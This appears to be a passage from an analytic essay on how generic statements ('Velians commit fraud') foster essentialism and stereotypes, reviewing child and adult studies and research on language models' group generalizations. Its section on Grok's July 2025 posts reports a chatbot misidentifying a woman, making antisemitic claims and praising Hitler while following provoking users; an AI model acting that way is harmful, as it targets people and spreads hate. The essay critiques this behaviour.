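Researchers disagree partly because they define essentialism differently. Rhodes and colleagues divide it into two beliefs that people can hold separately. One is that a category is a real division in the world, whose members are alike in ways we can't see. The other is that something inside the members, such as blood or genes, makes them the way they are. Most people hold both beliefs about tigers, for example, but neither about hammers.

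Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, argue that generics mainly encourage the first belief. They ran four studies with 739 adults in total. In the first, they asked separate questions about whether the Vawns, an invented people, were a kind and whether they had an essence. The table paraphrases four of the questions.

| Question | What Noyes and Keil take a "yes" to show | Could someone who thinks upbringing explains everything say "yes"? |
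|---|---|---|
| Are all Vawns basically the same underneath? | Vawns are a kind | Yes |
| Does it make sense to say that a person has a property because she is a Vawn? | Vawns are a kind | Yes |
| Do internal or microscopic properties cause how Vawns look and behave? | Vawns have an essence | No |
| Is it impossible for a Vawn to become a non-Vawn? | Vawns have an essence | Perhaps |

Generics had a large effect on answers to the questions about kinds and a small effect on answers to the questions about essences. In another study, generics raised essentialism only if the trait was biological. "Men grow beards" suggests an inner cause, while "women are underpaid" suggests something about employers.

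Neufeld and colleagues point out that the belief that all Vawns are the same underneath is close to what many researchers mean by essentialism. Some psychologists would therefore count the questions about that belief as measuring essentialism, and read the same data as showing a large effect.

A combined score for essentialism can hide whether generics affect beliefs about inheritance. Suppose researchers ask four questions, only one of which is about inheritance. After specific sentences, 30% of answers to the inheritance question are essentialist, as are 40% of answers to each of the other three. After generics, the figure for inheritance is still 30%, but the others rise to 60%. The average rises from 37.5% to 52.5%, so a researcher who reports only the average will say that generics increase essentialism, and one who reports only the inheritance question will say that they don't.

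Noyes and Keil make this criticism of the 2012 experiments, and in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development* (2020) they tested the two beliefs separately in 240 children aged four to nine. They used 16 generics to teach the children about a people called the Vawnsies. Some children heard biological generics, such as "Vawnsies have freckles on their feet", and others heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies think stones can come alive. To find out whether children saw Vawnsies as a kind, the researchers asked whether a person had the trait because he was a Vawnsie, and the children agreed 87% of the time. The researchers then described a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman and asked whether the baby would grow up to have the trait.

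| Age | Expected the baby to have the trait, biological generics | Expected the baby to have the trait, cultural generics |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | about 38% | about 38% |
| 6 to 7 | 69% | 23% |
| All children | 65% | 27% |

The youngest children gave much the same answers for both kinds of trait, and mostly expected upbringing to matter more than birth. This counts against the idea that young children assume an essence whenever they hear a generic. The older children judged each trait by common sense, as adults do.

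But the study had no group of children who answered the question about the baby after hearing only specific sentences. If such children had expected the trait 20% of the time, the youngest children's 38% would mean generics had nearly doubled essentialism. We also can't tell how much of the gap between 69% and 23%, if any, comes from generics. A child who heard that one particular Vawnsie had freckles on her feet might also expect her baby to have them. The 2019 study of adults is better evidence on this point because it compared generics with specific sentences.

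In another experiment reported by Rhodes and colleagues, children heard that Zarpies have striped hair either because they are born with it or because people teach them to paint it. Other children heard the same explanations about a single Zarpie. With either explanation, children who heard about Zarpies in general later saw Zarpies as more innately different than those who heard about only one. So for young children, a generic can apparently increase essentialism even when it describes a learned habit.

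Generics probably encourage people to treat a group as a kind. Whether they also make a trait seem innate depends on the trait and the listener's age, and possibly on which question the researcher asks. Fraud isn't obviously biological, so on Noyes and Keil's account "Velians commit benefit fraud" should lead few adults to think that Velians are innately prone to fraud.

That would reassure Velians only a little, since a landlord can refuse to rent to them without thinking they are dishonest by nature. If he believes that Velian families teach their children to cheat, he may accept that a Velian baby raised by adoptive parents would grow up honest, and his answer to the adoption question would not count as essentialist.

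Some traits can seem innate without harm. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* describes mixed evidence on whether essentialism is associated with prejudice, and helps explain it by separating beliefs about bodies from beliefs about behaviour. Among black participants asked about white people, only the belief that behaviour is biological predicted prejudice. Velians probably do inherit their dark hair, and believing this gives nobody a reason to avoid them. Rhodes and colleagues note that essentialist beliefs can even increase empathy for gay and transgender people.

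### Giving a social cause

If generics leave the cause of a pattern open, a speaker can state the cause, as Zhu proposes. Neufeld and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo told children and adults that a group of children played an invented ball game. Some participants got cues pointing to the players' circumstances, and others got cues pointing to the players themselves. Participants explained the pattern or judged explanations of it. With cues about circumstances, adults and even five- and six-year-olds readily gave structural explanations. Without those cues, most participants explained the pattern by something about the players, though this tendency weakened with age.

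In 2020, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo found the same pattern among adults who read about an invented immigrant group with more realistic traits. They concluded that minimal cues can produce a structural reading but that such readings are "not the default". So an adult who reads "Velians work in low-paid jobs" will probably think first of Velians' skills or ambition, unless the chatbot mentions the licensing boards.

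In another study, Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo found that structural cues reduced essentialist expectations in children aged three to eight. This study and the painted-hair experiment compared different things, so their results need not contradict each other. The table uses invented percentages of essentialist answers to show how they could both be true.

| Wording | No cause given | Social cause given |
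|---|---|---|
| "This Zarpie..." | 30% | 15% |
| "Zarpies..." | 50% | 35% |

Stating a social cause lowers the figure for the generic from 50% to 35%. Vasilyeva and colleagues made this kind of comparison. The hair experiment made the other kind, between a generic and a specific sentence that state the same social cause. Here the generic still produces more essentialism, 35% against 15%. A speaker who must use a generic should state the cause, but describing an individual instead, when possible, may reduce essentialism further.

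The listener also has to be able to understand the cause. Rhodes and colleagues say that four-year-olds can begin to understand structural causes that are simple and easy to see, but struggle with policies and cultural norms. A child will understand that Velian children don't use the playground because the gate is too narrow for their bicycles long before she understands professional licensing. Children are also somewhat more inclined than adults to assume that an unequal arrangement is justified, so an adult who mentions the licensing boards should explain why the rule is unfair, if it is.

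Most of these experiments use invented groups, so participants have no prior opinions about them. Shapira and colleagues found that adding structural explanations to generics reduced essentialism about invented groups but slightly increased it about real ones, such as Mexican immigrants. Readers who already held a stereotype may have taken the explanation as confirmation that the pattern was real and dismissed the rest as an excuse. Or the longer passage may have kept the stereotype in their minds for longer. The increase was small, and other researchers should try to replicate it before concluding that structural explanations backfire.

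This result is more relevant to Velians than the results about Zarpies are, because people in the Velians' country already have opinions about them. A chatbot that tells a suspicious user about the confusing income form may not change his view of Velians. The chatbot still has reason to mention the form if the case files show that it led to convictions, since the user can ask the benefits office to change it. But a developer shouldn't assume that adding a true social cause to a generic makes it harmless.

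### Generics that contradict a stereotype

In *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, Benitez, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes (2026) recorded 192 parents talking about gender with their three- to five-year-old children and measured the children's beliefs. Children whose parents used more generics about gender were more essentialist and held stronger stereotypes. This was true even for generics that were neutral or that contradicted a stereotype, such as "girls play football too".

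These are correlations, and children's stereotypes may influence how their parents speak. If a boy says that football is for boys, his mother is likely to answer that girls play football too, so his stereotype would have caused her generic. A parent's own beliefs could also cause both the parent's generics and the child's stereotypes. The 2012 experiment suggests that parents with essentialist views use more generics, and they may pass on those views in other ways, such as through the toys they buy. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign parents at random to use fewer generics for several months and then see whether the children's beliefs changed.

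According to Rhodes and colleagues, children's beliefs were predicted by how much of their parents' use of words for gender or race was generic, but not by how often their parents used those words. They add that parents who used a larger share of specific labels, as in "This girl plays football", had less essentialist children. This is hardly a second finding, though, because if every use of a gender word is either generic or specific, a larger share of one means a smaller share of the other.

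Both groups of researchers advise adults to give young children specific examples. That advice also makes sense for a chatbot that writes stories for children. A story about a Velian girl who repairs bicycles can interest a child in Velians without the line "Velians are good with their hands". Following the advice would do little harm even if the correlations turn out to have another explanation.

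It works less well for the Velian user, who generalized from five stories about specific people. In Hoicka and colleagues' first study, sentences with "this" did not reduce generalizing or essentializing compared with sentences with "some".

### Correcting a generic

When a user types "Velians are fraudsters", a chatbot's natural reply is "No, they aren't", which is also a claim about Velians in general. Rhodes and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests such a reply can still encourage essentialism about the group. Some children heard one speaker claim that Zarpies have striped hair and another reply "No they don't!" Other children heard the second speaker reply that *this* Zarpie has striped hair. The first group became more essentialist about Zarpies, even though the speakers they heard disagreed about the trait and agreed only that it made sense to talk about Zarpies in general.

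*Speaking of Kinds* reports two studies of how 497 children aged four to seven responded when a speaker's generic was corrected. When the speaker narrowed a generic to one individual, children were less likely to think that belonging to the category explained what its members were like. When the speaker broadened a generic about gender to a larger category, for example by replacing "girls" with "kids", children were less likely to endorse rules about how each sex should behave. Neither correction changed beliefs about whether children inherit the trait. This fits Noyes and Keil's view that a generic mainly affects whether people see a group as a kind, and that beliefs about inheritance also depend on something else.

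A chatbot can use both corrections, narrowing the claim by replying that courts convicted the five people in the stories and broadening it by adding that people from every community commit benefit fraud. The second reply needs evidence too, but a few convictions from each community would be enough. Adults may not respond as young children do, but these replies are at least as accurate as "Velians aren't fraudsters", and harder for a hostile user to refute with a sixth story.

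Complimenting one group can also lead to an unintended inference about another. Children who heard that Zarpies were good at painting inferred that another group, the Gorps, were not, as long as they thought the speaker knew about both groups. They apparently reasoned that the speaker would otherwise have mentioned the Gorps. Many users think a chatbot knows about every group, so if it calls Velians hard-working, they may infer that the Velians' neighbours are less so.

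### Nouns for groups

A group noun can make a trait seem more lasting even in a sentence about one person. "An immigrant" sounds more like a statement of what someone is now than "a person who immigrated", which describes something the person did, perhaps forty years ago. In 1999 Gelman and Heyman found that children expected a girl's habit to last longer if they heard that she was "a carrot-eater" than if they heard that she ate carrots whenever she could. Carnaghi and colleagues (2008) compared nouns with adjectives in descriptions of people. Beukeboom cites both studies as evidence that strong labels make a category seem more unified and more distinct from others.

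The framework Beukeboom developed with Christian Burgers connects language to three beliefs about a group: how much it forms a single unit (entitativity), what its members are like, and how fixed those traits are (essentialism). A football team is high in entitativity, while people born in March have almost none. People can see a group as a unit without believing it has an essence, since nobody thinks a goalkeeper was born a member of her team. But according to Beukeboom, stereotypes are strongest when people believe both that a group is a unit and that its traits are fixed.

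The influence goes in both directions, because people also use more generic references for groups they already see as units. Beukeboom gives the example of the yellow vests, a French protest movement. At first a speaker might have to say "those people who are protesting in Paris and wearing yellow vests". Once listeners know whom she means, "the yellow vests" is enough. The short name makes it easier to forget that the protesters may have had little in common except the vests.

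A noun also leaves out other information. "The 30-year-old woman from Germany" gives a listener three facts about someone, while "the German" gives only one. A chatbot shortening a news story can likewise turn "a 52-year-old cleaner who moved here from Velia as a child" into "a Velian", and readers lose the details that might have made them think of her as a cleaner or a neighbour. The summary may later call her "the fraudster", which identifies her only by the offence.

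Replacing nouns with descriptions only solves part of the problem. "People who immigrated work in low-paid jobs" contains no group noun, but it is still a generic, and a reader may still wonder what is wrong with people who immigrated. Participants in the Zarpie experiments showed less essentialism after "This Zarpie" than after "Zarpies", although both contain the noun. To avoid making traits seem innate, a chatbot should probably focus more on whether a sentence generalizes than on whether it contains a noun. Some descriptions are also needlessly long, such as "a person who works in nursing" instead of "a nurse".

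"Nurse" is an informative group term, because a patient who hears it knows what to ask the person for. "Velian" is informative in a report on letting agents, because agents who see a Velian surname are reacting to the person being Velian. It is somewhat informative to a hospital that needs an interpreter, but "speaks Velian" would be better, since 3% of Velian adults don't speak it. If a licensing board rejects Velian diplomas, the best term is "people with Velian diplomas", which includes a neighbour who studied in Velia and leaves out Velians who went to university in their new country.

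In the five news stories, the word "Velian" mostly just puts people in a category. A chatbot can test this by deleting the word and checking whether the reader loses anything important. In the story of the man who claimed housing benefit at two addresses, the reader doesn't. The chatbot has to use the word when a user asks about Velians, but it could leave it out when someone asks how people commit benefit fraud.

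## How well language models generalize about groups

A chatbot needs good judgement about groups to follow advice on which words to avoid, and researchers have only partly tested whether models have that judgement. Many of their tests used models that are now old, and none of the tests in this section included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Choosing between two groups

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a version of Hamilton and Gifford's experiment with the same numbers of good and bad acts as the original. The models read 39 statements about animals in two groups, such as one about a squirrel who shared his winter nuts with a turtle. In each group, 69% of the acts were good (18 of 26 in the larger group and 9 of 13 in the smaller). The model then chose which group its teammate for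 a "Forest Gathering" should come from. Each model did this 100 times, and 99 people did it once each.

People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, while the models averaged 15%, ranging from 4% for GPT-3.5 to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-5.2, the newest model, chose it 12% of the time. Mai and colleagues conclude that the models inferred a link between the larger group and good behaviour that the evidence didn't support.

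But choosing the larger group need not be a mistake. With the Beta(1, 1) prior that Costello and Watts used, the estimated shares of good acts are

Larger group: (18 + 1) / (26 + 2) = 67.9%

Smaller group: (9 + 1) / (13 + 2) = 66.7%

Anyone with these estimates who wanted the best teammate would pick the larger group every time, even though they thought the two groups were almost equally good. So we can't tell from the 15% whether the models overestimated the difference. Mai and colleagues could have found out by asking for each group's share of good acts, as Hamilton and Gifford did, but they asked only for a choice based on a "general impression".

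A control experiment with four of the models is stronger evidence of a mistake. The larger group had 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, while the smaller group still had 9 and 4. The smaller group now had the higher share of good acts, 69% against 67%, and its estimate is also higher with a Beta(1, 1) prior, 66.7% against 65.4%. In another control, both groups had 9 good acts and 4 bad ones.

| Model | Chose the originally smaller group when both groups had 13 statements | Chose the smaller group when it was slightly better |
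|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 35% |

All four models usually chose the larger group even though it was worse. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 tended to avoid the other group even when the two were the same size and equally good, perhaps because of the animals' names or particular acts. The number of statements can explain only the drop from one column to the next. With 100 answers in each condition, GPT-5.2's ten-point drop could be due to chance.

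The smaller group's advantage is also so slight that a different prior reverses it. Someone who starts with a firmer expectation of 50%, such as Beta(3, 3), would estimate 63.3% for the larger group and 63.2% for the smaller one. A better test would use a wider gap, such as 9 good acts out of 10 in one group and 15 out of 30 in the other. A model that only counts good acts would rate the second group higher, which no reasonable prior would justify.

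Some models do seem to have counted positive statements. Mai and colleagues often found, in the explanations of three small models, the assumption that a group with more positive statements was better. But the four models in the control experiments could use proportions when the amounts of evidence were equal. With 13 statements about each group, they chose a group with 7 good acts over one with 9 only 20% to 39% of the time.

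Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt helped a little, with models choosing the smaller group about 26% of the time on average, still 20 percentage points below the rate for people. Mai and colleagues also told three small models to label every statement, calculate each group's share of good acts and ignore the totals. Following these instructions should have produced a tie, but only one model, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek's output, chose the smaller group half the time. The other two models' rates rose from 17% to 25% and from 11% to 24%.

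The models favored the larger group less strongly when choosing between two companies to invest in. They picked the company with fewer statements 31% of the time, compared with 40% for people. GPT-5.2 picked it 43% of the time. A model's unequal treatment of two groups in one task may therefore nearly disappear in another.

Suppose a landlord gives a chatbot 26 references for other tenants and 13 for Velians, with the same share of good references for both, and asks which community to rent to. Velians would get almost half the flats if landlords chose as Mai's participants did, but about one in eight if they all followed a model that chose as GPT-5.2 did in the animal task. A model can cause this harm even if its reason is defensible, because it breaks nearly every tie the same way. The chatbot should say that the references give no reason to prefer either community, and suggest judging each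 applicant by their own references.

The models also tended to connect events on thin evidence. In one scenario, emails between a worker's boss and a colleague suddenly increase the day before the worker learns that he won't get a promotion. Mai and colleagues asked how likely it was that the colleague had something to do with the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant "uncertain". Across this scenario and a similar one, people's answers averaged 4.3 and the models' averaged 5.4. An answer of 5 isn't clearly wrong, since office politics do affect promotions. But GPT-5.2's average was 6.2, which is hard to defend when the emails could have been about anything. When Mai and colleagues added that the decision had come before the emails, GPT-5.2's average fell to about 2.6. The models could evidently use contrary evidence, but the Velian user hasn't supplied any.

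Mai and colleagues chose the statements themselves and gave the models all of them. They didn't test whether a model would notice that a user had selected cases by their outcome, or whether it would ask how the user had found those cases, as it should in the Velian conversation.

### Predicting what a group thinks

Users also ask about groups without supplying any cases. A charity might ask a chatbot how Velians would react to a poster. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) studied such predictions with four inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no settled meaning for a group to share. They asked 300 people which objects, concepts and feelings the pictures brought to mind. For each pair of groups, about 300 other people predicted what members of the two groups would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama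 3.2 11B did both tasks.

To measure how much the groups' answers differed, the researchers showed each set of words to a model and asked which of the two groups it came from. If the groups' answers were indistinguishable, the model would be right about 50% of the time. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Groups | People's own answers | People's predictions | GPT-4o mini's predictions |
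|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49% | 65% | 90% |
| Men and women | 54% | 75% | 85% |
| Extroverts and introverts | 60% | 77% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 51% | 75% | 95% |
| Morning and night people | 52% | 78% | 97% |

With Llama as a second judge, people's predictions scored from 57% to 79%, and GPT-4o mini's scored from 71% to 99.6%. People's politics had almost no relation to what they saw in an inkblot. People still expected some difference between the parties, and GPT-4o mini's predictions differed so much by party that the judge could nearly always tell the parties apart.

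Zhao and colleagues encouraged the models to invent differences between the groups by falsely telling them that research had found significant ones. They told people the same thing, but people's predictions for the two groups were much more alike than the models' predictions.

A model can also make two similar groups look completely different by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose 55% of city people see a building in a picture and 45% see a tree, and the percentages are reversed for country people. Someone who guesses where people live from their answers will be right 55% of the time. If a model predicts "building" for every city person and "tree" for every country person, someone who guesses from those predictions will be right every time. Each prediction is the best single guess, but a reader who sees a hundred of them will think that city people never see a tree.

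Zhao and colleagues say the models made up differences unrelated to what members of the groups had said, which they consider worse than people's exaggeration of small real tendencies. They call this "stereotype hallucination". They base this partly on two-dimensional maps of the answers' meanings, where the models' predictions lie far from people's answers. Such maps leave out a lot of information, so they are weaker evidence than the scores in the table. People's answers also barely differed by group for most of the pairs, so there was little real difference for anyone to exaggerate.

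According to the abstract, the models still invented stereotypes after fine-tuning, or further training, on participants' answers. The methods section describes a more limited experiment, in which the researchers put one person's answers about three pictures into GPT-4o mini's prompt and asked it to answer as that person for a fourth. Its answers were too similar from one person to the next, but they hardly differed between groups. This experiment didn't involve predictions about groups, so we don't know whether human answers would have removed the invented differences. Both models are also small and date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

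For some groups, a model's training text supplies a stereotype even when the user doesn't. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) counted how often models cast each group in a negative role when writing debates in several languages. In debates about terrorism, the models gave that role to Arabs more than 80% of the time in 27 of 28 combinations of model and language. An even split would have given each group 20%. In English debates about backwardness, GPT-4o gave the role to Africans 58% of the time. The models hardly ever gave a negative role to Westerners.

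A language model can associate Arabs with terrorism through the characters it casts in a debate, without ever claiming that Arabs are terrorists. A user who asks for twenty such debates will read much the same association twenty times.

### Which generics models accept

If a user types a generic, a model has to judge whether to accept it. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate generics such as "ducks lay eggs", and compared the ratings with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's answers:

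A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

The acceptability of a generic, rated from −3 to 3, depends on how likely a member of the kind is to have the trait, from 0 to 100, and on cue validity, which measures how likely something with the trait is to belong to the kind, from −3 to 3. When the likelihood of having the trait is 10, raising cue validity from −1 to 2 lifts acceptability from about −2.5 to 0.7, turning a rejection into an acceptance. When the likelihood is 90, the same change only lifts acceptability from about 1.5 to 2.3. The distinctiveness of a trait therefore matters most when the trait is rare.

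Fraud among Velians is rare and not distinctive. P is 2, and C is low because nine out of ten offenders aren't Velian. If C is −2, the formula gives −4, which is below the bottom of the scale. Velians offend at about twice the rate of other adults, but they are too few to make up more than a tenth of offenders. Cue validity can therefore be low for a small community even when relative prevalence is high. However, the formula uses people's estimates instead of true rates, so someone who believes that half of Velians cheat and that most cheats are Velian would still accept the generic.

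The models combined prevalence and cue validity much as people do, though less clearly. They could identify striking traits but gave them almost no extra weight. This suggests that a model won't accept "Velians commit benefit fraud" on weaker evidence just because fraud is harmful. The twelve models include Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, so the evidence is fairly recent. But Abassy and colleagues grouped the sentences by form, separating those like "dogs are mammals" from those like "ducks lay eggs", so we can't assume the result holds for sentences about an immigrant community.

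The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it judged the sentence factually true. This explains little, because asking whether "ducks lay eggs" is accurate is almost the same as asking whether it is acceptable. We would also need to know where the model's factual judgments came from. If it learned about Velians mainly from crime reports, it could accept the generic about fraud while still basing its answer on what it judged true.

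A model that accepts a generic may then apply it to a person. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether 28 models could reason from generics to conclusions that hold unless we learn otherwise. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can conclude that Tweety flies, but we should withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Several of the best models did well on many of these problems, but most models either treated generics as "all" statements or failed to distinguish a reasonable conclusion from a guaranteed one. Step-by-step reasoning had helped in the animal task, but here it often reduced accuracy, by about 11 points on average among models that had scored above 75% without it.

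The reasoning that earns a high score on this test could cause problems in a benefits office. Given "Velians commit benefit fraud" and "Anna is a Velian", the answer that fits the pattern is that Anna commits benefit fraud. If 2% of Velians do, that conclusion is wrong for the other 98%. Kirkpatrick and Sterken left out background knowledge to study the logic alone, so the test doesn't measure whether a model accepts the right generics or requests a rate when it needs one.

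### Summaries that broaden a claim

A model can also start with an accurate figure and lose it in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. If a report states that 31% of Velians in one town worked in hotels last spring, a summary could drop the number and say "Velians work in hotels", change the past tense to the present, or turn the finding into advice, such as "hotels should recruit Velians".

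They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Newer models summarized 100 medical abstracts, first after a simple request and then after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries contained at least one of these broader conclusions in each case.

| Text | Simple request | Instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
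| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models given that instruction broaden claims more often. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. Users who want to keep the figures would probably do better to ask for them explicitly.

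Peters and Chin-Yee report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, and recommend Claude for summaries. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many texts with broad conclusions as the original authors did. ChatGPT-4.5 produced only slightly more, yet it did differ significantly in the same analysis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results support the recommendation better.

Some of the broadening is trivial. One summary counted as broader than its source because it said that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer, while the original said "was associated". Other changes could mislead a doctor. In one trial, two doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, most of whom were presumably already taking other treatments. Llama 3.3 described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people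 with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether a summary matched the text, not whether its claims were true, so the original researchers might have agreed with some of the broader claims.

They also compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, which the abstract describes as nearly five times more likely. The difference in likelihood is smaller than that. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalized broadly, their odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. The models' odds would be 4.85 times that, or 3.2, which corresponds to about 76% of their summaries. The models would then be a little less than twice as likely to generalize, which is still a large difference.

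The most common change in the summaries was from a quantified statement to a generic, such as from "31% of Velians worked in hotels" to "Velians work in hotels". However, Peters and Chin-Yee studied science and medicine, not communities like the Velians. They tested their newest models in March 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

### Generics in longer texts

Models also use many generics when they write from scratch. In *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts*, Fomsgaard, Pastor and colleagues (2026) scored each clause of an essay 1 if it was clearly generic, 0.5 if partly generic and 0 otherwise, then averaged these scores. An essay with ten clauses, five clearly generic and two partly generic, scores (5 + 1) / 10 = 0.6.

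Human essays most often scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and models' essays between 0.7 and 0.8. ChatGPT 5.2 was among the models furthest from the human writers. The software's scores matched human ratings only moderately overall, but they largely matched on which texts were the most generic.

The difference may be harmless, because a student writing about smartphones can draw on personal experience, such as her brother losing his phone, and a model has none. Fomsgaard and colleagues found that prompts asking for personal experience tended to produce less generic essays. The score also covers every kind of generic, so an essay could score 0.8 by saying that phones distract drivers, without ever mentioning a social group.

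Generics may be harder to notice in a well-organized text. Some models, especially earlier versions of ChatGPT, tended to follow one generic with another that elaborated on it. A chatbot might write that Velians value family, which helps them run small businesses, which bring life to neglected streets. Each clause seems to support the one before, but none gives evidence. Drawing on earlier research on persuasion, Fomsgaard and colleagues suggest that this informative style makes readers less resistant to an argument, but they didn't test how readers responded to the essays.

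### Counting generalizations automatically

Developers can't read a million answers to find out how often a model generalizes about groups, so they usually have to use another model to judge them. *Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) used this method on about 1.1 million answers from three small models to questions posted on Reddit forums devoted to seven countries. The judge model looked for sentences that named a group and gave the whole group a lasting trait. Of the three models tested, Ministral generalized most often.

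Two people then checked a sample of the judge's labels. They agreed with at least 98% of the labels that reported no generalization but only 71% of those that reported one, so about three in ten of the reported generalizations were false alarms.

The judge's false alarms distort a comparison between models mainly when they are more common for one model than for another. Suppose the judge flags 300 of one model's answers and 200 of another's, and is right about 60% of the first model's and 90% of the second's. Each model then really generalized 180 times, so the apparent difference between them comes entirely from the judge's errors. Yet the judge would be right about 72% of the flags overall, which is close to the real figure. The ranking of the three models is therefore uncertain unless people check enough flagged answers from each one.

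Even a perfect judge would need a sensible rule about what to flag. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for wording in news that can bias readers, treats unqualified generics about groups as stereotyping but exempts statistics with qualifiers such as "on average". Its example of an acceptable passage describes the barriers that children from low-income households face in education. That passage is also a generic about a social group, presumably acceptable because it describes the children's circumstances rather than attributing a trait to them.

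That is a reasonable exception, and close to Zhu's view, but it means that grammar alone can't settle whether a sentence is a stereotype.

### The Grok posts of July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generalized about Jews in public replies to users on the social network X. According to PolitiFact, the episode began when a troll account with a Jewish surname posted a cruel message about children who had died in floods in Texas. Grok linked the name to a woman in a screenshot and implied that the surname was significant. When users asked what this meant, Grok wrote that people with such surnames kept turning up among extreme left-wing activists. It later posted praise of Hitler, and xAI deleted many of the posts.

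Grok had no real case to generalize from. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the X account Grok had named appeared unrelated to the woman. NPR also found what seemed to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the floods. CBS News reported that Grok posted several times that it had misidentified her but kept making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. If its claim about Jewish people had depended on this case, withdrawing the case should have led it to withdraw the claim or at least look for other evidence.

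Even a list of real cases would have proved nothing if Grok or its users had picked out only Jewish surnames. Suppose Velians write 5% of the abusive posts on a website and make up 5% of the adult population. Someone who reads 1,000 abusive posts and remarks on the author's surname only when it is Velian will collect 50 examples. He would still collect about 26 if Velians were half as likely as other people to write such posts. Either list may look like a pattern to him because he has ignored the hundreds of abusive posts by everyone else.

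Grok's output also included a caveat that the supposed pattern didn't always hold. The caveat made the claim sound more careful without adding support for it, since the output included no rate for Jewish people or for anyone else.

NPR linked the posts to an instruction that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a chatbot. The instruction was not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed it on the day of the posts. CBS News reported that Musk blamed the posts on Grok following users' prompts too readily. Both the instruction and this compliance could have contributed, since some users were deliberately provoking Grok.

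The instruction called for evidence, but Grok evidently failed to apply that condition. To do so, it would have had to check who the woman was before naming her, and then find out how often people with other surnames made similar posts. A developer who tells a model to make only well-substantiated claims about groups should test whether it can do this.

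## Hedging a single incident, a statistic and a generic

A hedge improves a claim only if it addresses what is wrong with the claim. Grok's caveat allowed for exceptions to a pattern in Jewish surnames, but the question was whether there was any pattern at all.

An epistemic hedge, such as "may" or "the study suggests", expresses doubt about whether a claim is true. A scope hedge, such as "in one town last spring", limits a claim to particular people, places or times. An individuation hedge reminds readers that members of a group differ. A chatbot that uses the wrong kind of hedge can sound careful without correcting the error in its claim.

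| What is wrong | A hedge that leaves the error in place | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| A survey of 200 Velians in one town has become a claim about all Velians | "Velians may commit benefit fraud" | "In a survey of 200 Velians in one town, three people admitted to benefit fraud" |
| Nobody has any evidence for a rumour | "Velians in the harbour district commit benefit fraud" | "I found no evidence for this" |
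| A landlord applies the rate for all Velians to one applicant | "An audit suggests that 2% of Velians commit benefit fraud" | "That rate can't show whether this applicant has committed fraud" |

The wording about the harbour district could do more harm than the original rumour. The accusation covers fewer people, but their neighbours know where they live and could target them.

"Some Velians may commit benefit fraud" contains two hedges and is still a bad answer to the Velian user. "Some" requires only one fraudster, and "may" doesn't require even that, so nothing in the benefits office's files could refute the sentence. It is equally true of other groups, such as dentists. Since it gives readers no information about Velians, they may look for another reason why the chatbot mentioned Velians, and the obvious reason would be a link between Velians and fraud.

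### A single incident

A report of one incident should identify the person, the time and the place, though it needn't give a name. "In March a court in the capital convicted a man of claiming housing benefit at two addresses" is specific enough for someone to check. Such details also prevent double counting. If two of the user's five stories come from different newspapers but cover the same trial, the user has only four cases. A chatbot that reduces each story to "a Velian cheated on benefits" will miss the duplicate. "Convicted" is also safer than "cheated", because the woman who entered her monthly wages in the weekly box didn't intend to cheat anyone.

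The group label belongs in the report only if it is relevant. Saul describes a shopkeeper who said that a friend's friend, who is Asian, abuses his wife, and that many Asian men are abusive to women. Both statements could well be true, since many men in every ethnic group abuse women, but the shopkeeper implied that ethnicity was relevant by mentioning it.

Philosophers call an unstated claim of this kind a conversational implicature. A generic can carry one too. Saul's example is "People with tonsils are violent", which would be baffling unless tonsils had some connection with violence. But neither of the shopkeeper's remarks was a generic, so a chatbot can avoid every generic and still imply something about a group. On this account, the speaker implies only that ethnicity is relevant. Even for generics, Saul doubts Haslanger's view that they usually imply something about a group's nature,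 because listeners rarely need to assume that to make sense of them.

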